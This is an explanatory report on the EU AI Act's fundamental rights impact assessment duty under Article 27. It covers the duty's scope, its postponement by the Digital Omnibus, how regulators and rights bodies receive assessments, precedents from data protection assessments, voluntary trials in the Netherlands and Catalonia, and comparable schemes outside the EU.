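In Canada, the United States and Australia, no regulator automatically receives an agency's assessment of its AI. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring an organisation to send a regulator the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), though the organisation doesn't have to wait for an answer. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, so the best evidence for now is the legal text, some voluntary trials, and the record of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the most similar existing duty.

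### What Article 27 requires

The duty falls on "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use an AI system, not on the "providers" that develop or sell it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists the deployers that must assess a high-risk system before using it: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt. A private employer that sorts job applications with AI normally has no such duty, although the Act treats hiring software as high-risk.

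The assessment requirement would probably cover the welfare ministry's fraud model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A listed system that profiles people stays in the high-risk category even if it only does preparatory work, such as picking cases for investigation.

The ministry's FRIA would have to cover six things:

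1. how the ministry will use the model in its own procedures
2. how long and how often it will use the model
3. which kinds of people and groups the model is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of what the supplier has disclosed
5. how people will oversee the model, following the supplier's instructions
6. what the ministry will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

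The fourth item is the most important, but the ministry could write "delayed payments to parents" and give no figures. The sixth mainly covers what to do after something has gone wrong. Article 27 does not require the ministry to compare the model with alternatives, explain why the benefits justify the risks, or consult anyone. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, suggests that deployers could involve affected groups and independent experts.

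The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the supplier has done. That saves work, but a supplier's assessment can't show how often the model will wrongly flag a particular ministry's claimants. The deployer must update the FRIA if it "considers" that something in the assessment has changed, so a ministry using the system decides whether a new version of the software requires an update.

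### A later start and an unfinished form

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it by 16 months. The European Parliament voted for the change less than seven weeks before the old deadline, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

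Systems already in use have longer to comply. Most of the Act does not apply to them until their design changes significantly, although this exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A ministry that started using a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore wait almost three years before doing a FRIA, which would be too late to inform the decision to use the model.

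According to a recital in the Omnibus, the exemption also covers copies sold after the deadline if the supplier sold at least one copy of the same unchanged product before it. A ministry that bought such software in 2029 might try to claim the exemption. Canada's exemption for older systems has no end date, so the European rule is still stricter in that respect.

Deployers will have to complete an official template, which the European Commission's AI Office has drafted with help from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* dates the draft to 16 November 2026 and invites comments until 15 January 2027. The Commission asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on their own systems. It plans to put the final version online as an automated tool.

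The draft follows the structure of Article 27. The draft's exact questions matter because Scottish officials mostly kept to the questions on their child rights form, and European Commission officials seldom explained why they left out a topic that had no main heading. A question asking for the system's error rate in each affected group would fit under the fourth item, and officials would find it much harder to answer with a general assurance.

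### Where the assessment goes

Suppose the welfare ministry finishes its FRIA in January 2028. It must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, and submit the completed template. The ministry may be exempt in an emergency if the authority has let the system into use without the normal checks. Article 27 sets no deadline for the authority to read the FRIA and gives it no power to approve or reject one, so the ministry can start using the model the day after it notifies the authority.

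The authority must still investigate later if it has good reason to think that a system endangers people's rights, and it can order changes or have the system withdrawn. But it has to open the investigation itself, probably while many other FRIAs are waiting.

The data protection authority may never hear about the model, because the ministry has to consult the authority only if the DPIA finds a high risk that the ministry can't reduce. The authority then normally has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend to fourteen, and it can forbid the ministry to process the data. But the ministry can avoid the consultation, and with it a possible ban, by rating the remaining risk as moderate.

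Article 77 gives a role to a third group, the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and children's ombudspersons. Under the pre-Omnibus wording, shown alongside the new text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, these bodies could request documents about the listed high-risk systems and had to tell the market surveillance authority when they did. They now ask that authority for the documents, and it "shall grant" access if they need them for their work. If the authority doesn't have the documents, it must get them from the ministry or the supplier without undue delay.

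This adds a step, but an ombudsperson doesn't have to argue with a reluctant supplier alone. The new text is no longer limited to the listed high-risk systems, and rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the ministry directly. If the documents don't settle whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, a rights body can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test and involve that body closely. None of the three governments in the previous section gives an equality body comparable powers.

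| Exchange | What EU law provides |
|---|---|
| The ministry sends its FRIA to the market surveillance authority | Required, with an emergency exception |
| The ministry consults the data protection authority | Required only if the DPIA leaves a high risk |
| The market surveillance authority forwards each FRIA to the rights bodies | Not required |
| It tells them when its own investigation finds a risk to rights | Required |
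| A rights body asks for documents | Permitted; the authority must supply what the body needs |
| A rights body asks for a technical test | Permitted if the documents are insufficient; the authority must organise it |
| An authority approves or rejects the FRIA | Not provided for |

The gap is in the third row, where the children's ombudsperson can get the FRIA by asking for it but first has to know that the model exists. The Omnibus requires the authorities to cooperate closely and exchange information "where necessary". A market surveillance authority could treat that as a reason to forward every FRIA on benefits to the ombudsperson, but it could also wait for a request, especially if it is busy.

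A public EU database should help rights bodies find high-risk systems, because public authorities must register theirs in it with a summary of the FRIA's findings. Police, migration and border agencies use a closed section, so the public part leaves out the systems that some rights bodies would most want to find. The ministry must also tell claimants that it uses the model in decisions about them, so some may complain to the ombudsperson. But a rights body that obtains the full documents must keep them confidential under the Act, so it may not be able to tell those claimants what it has read.

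The Omnibus also eases the conflict over whether a ministry may keep sensitive data to test for bias. Deployers of high-risk AI can now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. But they don't have to run such a test, and they must not give anyone else access to the data. An equality body may therefore have to ask the ministry to run the test and send back the totals, as journalists did in Amsterdam.

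### Which authorities governments have named

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities and a second authority to oversee the organisations that certify AI products. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had clearly designated both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had made a partial start and six had designated neither. In August 2026, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission can take legal action over such delays.

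These delays now affect the rights bodies too, because the Omnibus routes their Article 77 requests through the market surveillance authority. In countries without that authority, the rights bodies can't use the new route. The first FRIAs won't arrive until December 2027, so governments have until then to set one up.

EU countries had until 2 November 2024 to publish lists of their fundamental rights bodies. Many met the deadline at least in part, but Italy did not, according to Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*. Portugal's *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights under Article 77* was on time and includes the telecoms regulator. Austria lists its data protection authority and its ombudsman board, which also covers child protection. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Digital Austria invites other organisations to apply if they think they qualify.

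Ireland named nine bodies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act*. They include the Data Protection Commission, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Ombudsman for Children, all of which would have an interest in a fraud model for family benefits. The list also includes the Environmental Protection Agency and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, which will presumably use the power less often.

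The AI Act requires governments to give their market surveillance authorities enough money and skilled staff, but Article 77 lets them name rights bodies without doing the same. There appears to be no public comparison of which governments have given these bodies extra money for the work. The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026) covers a Commission report of 3 December, which says that national rights bodies need reliable resources and technical expertise. About a fifth of them reported problems such as legal changes that threaten their independence or intimidation of their leaders. An ombudsperson without technical staff could receive a file on a machine learning model that nobody in the office can understand.

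### What data protection assessments have achieved

EU law has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since May 2018. Three cases show how such a duty can work when a regulator or campaigner takes an interest.

In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after one of its schools tried out facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks. The authority found that the school board had no valid legal basis for using such sensitive data, had not properly assessed the risks, and should have consulted the authority first.

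England's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, Test and Trace, began in May 2020 without an overall DPIA. The government admitted this in July, after campaigners at the Open Rights Group threatened legal action. As with the Welsh school closures, officials skipped the assessment in an emergency that affected almost everyone.

The third case is closer to what advocates of the FRIA hope for. In 2023 Snap added an AI chatbot to Snapchat, an app that many teenagers use. That October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks, particularly to children aged 13 to 17. If the notice had become final, Snap might have had to withdraw the chatbot in the UK until it produced an adequate assessment. The chatbot stayed available throughout, and the regulator accepted Snap's revised DPIA in May 2024. Snap had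 assessed the chatbot several times before the notice, so the threat of enforcement seems to have produced an adequate assessment when the legal duty alone had not.

In all three cases, the regulator or the campaigners acted after the system was in use. Three well-known disputes can't show how often DPIAs improve projects without a public dispute, and outsiders rarely find out because organisations don't have to publish their DPIAs. But the cases suggest that intervention under the FRIA may also come late, although the market surveillance authority will at least know from the start that a system exists.

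The original Article 27 required a FRIA to "complement" an existing DPIA. The Omnibus now lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This avoids describing the same database twice, but any mistakes in the DPIA can carry over. For example, a FRIA that borrowed from the police's DPIA in the Bridges case would have repeated its mistake about the right to private life.

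### Trials in the Netherlands and Catalonia

The Dutch government has had a voluntary assessment of this kind, the IAMA, since 2021. Researchers at Utrecht University developed this human rights and algorithms assessment for the interior ministry. Managers, lawyers, data scientists and other officials use its questions to discuss why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, and what staff will do with the results. They then work out which rights the algorithm affects and whether its aim justifies the interference, a question that Article 27 leaves out.

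By 2024, Dutch public bodies had used the IAMA to assess 15 algorithms with outside guidance. That is a reasonable number for testing whether officials can follow the method. But no law required these organisations to take part, so they were presumably more willing than average, and the trials can't show how a ministry would behave if it suspected the results would be embarrassing.

In Catalonia, the data protection authority, APDCAT, took the lead by publishing its own FRIA method in January 2025. The method was tried on four systems: a platform that analyses students' learning, a tool for managing staff, software that supports cancer treatment, and a voice assistant for people over 65. Four cases are too few to estimate how often a FRIA changes a system, but other organisations can use the published examples as models.

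*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program that the authority released for deployers in October 2026. The program rates each affected right on four risk indicators. In Canada's single score, good data security could partly offset a serious risk to equality. Separate ratings make such a risk harder to hide, though the deployer still chooses the ratings.

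A Catalan network of data protection officers (dpdenxarxa.cat) also offers a combined form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. The 64-page form has separate headings for children's data and for the opinions of the people affected.

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor who helped develop the Catalan method, has since written advice for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026). It includes a section on involving affected people but carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Deployers who adopt any of these methods will still have to fill in the Commission's template.

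Unlike the oversight bodies in most of the earlier examples, APDCAT offered its knowledge to other organisations before the law required them to assess anything. But its expertise is in data protection, so it would need help from equality and children's bodies to judge the other rights its form covers.

### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics who want stronger protection for rights think the FRIA covers too little and could become a formality. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. They also draw attention to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. The welfare ministry could test its model separately on women and on immigrants and still miss a high error rate among immigrant women.

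The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published a guide to going beyond the minimum required for a FRIA. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, they want the assessment to be a meaningful part of how organisations run AI rather than just formal compliance. However, the most likely readers are organisations that already care about rights, as with England's optional children's template.

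Governments and businesses worry more about the cost. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Omnibus to simplify the AI Act, and the final text calls the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". A ministry that uses one AI tool may need a DPIA and a FRIA, and its supplier must separately document that the tool meets the Act's technical requirements, even though much of this paperwork describes the same software.

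The complaint about duplication is fair, and letting deployers reuse their data protection impact assessment largely resolves it. The 16-month delay doesn't reduce duplication, since deployers will face the same forms in 2027. The critics worry mainly about what happens to a FRIA after the ministry sends it. The Omnibus made only one useful change there, obliging the market surveillance authority to hand over documents when a rights body asks.

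### Other schemes outside the EU

South Korea, which Prabhakar and colleagues say has a comprehensive AI statute, imposes a weaker duty than the EU. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, companies that offer products or services using "high-impact" AI should make an effort to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand. Public bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to do an assessment, which European law does not. But unless somebody checks the assessment's quality, an agency could reward a supplier just for having one.

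The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Its four parts are analysing the context, engaging with the people affected, assessing the risks and impacts, and planning how to reduce them. Consultation therefore has a much bigger role in HUDERIA than in Article 27. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance that accompanies the organisation's treaty on AI.

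Binding duties are also rare for the general-purpose models that many agencies' tools rely on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, banning certain practices and reporting incidents in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer at the frontier of AI. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found.

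Schwab and colleagues found no binding requirement outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. They studied rules for developers, so their figures don't measure how many governments make agencies assess the AI they use. But rules for developers affect agencies' assessments, because an agency can pass on only what its supplier knows and is willing to share. If a welfare ministry outside the EU copied Article 27, it might reach the fourth item, the specific risks of harm, and find that the developer of the underlying model had never been required to test for them.
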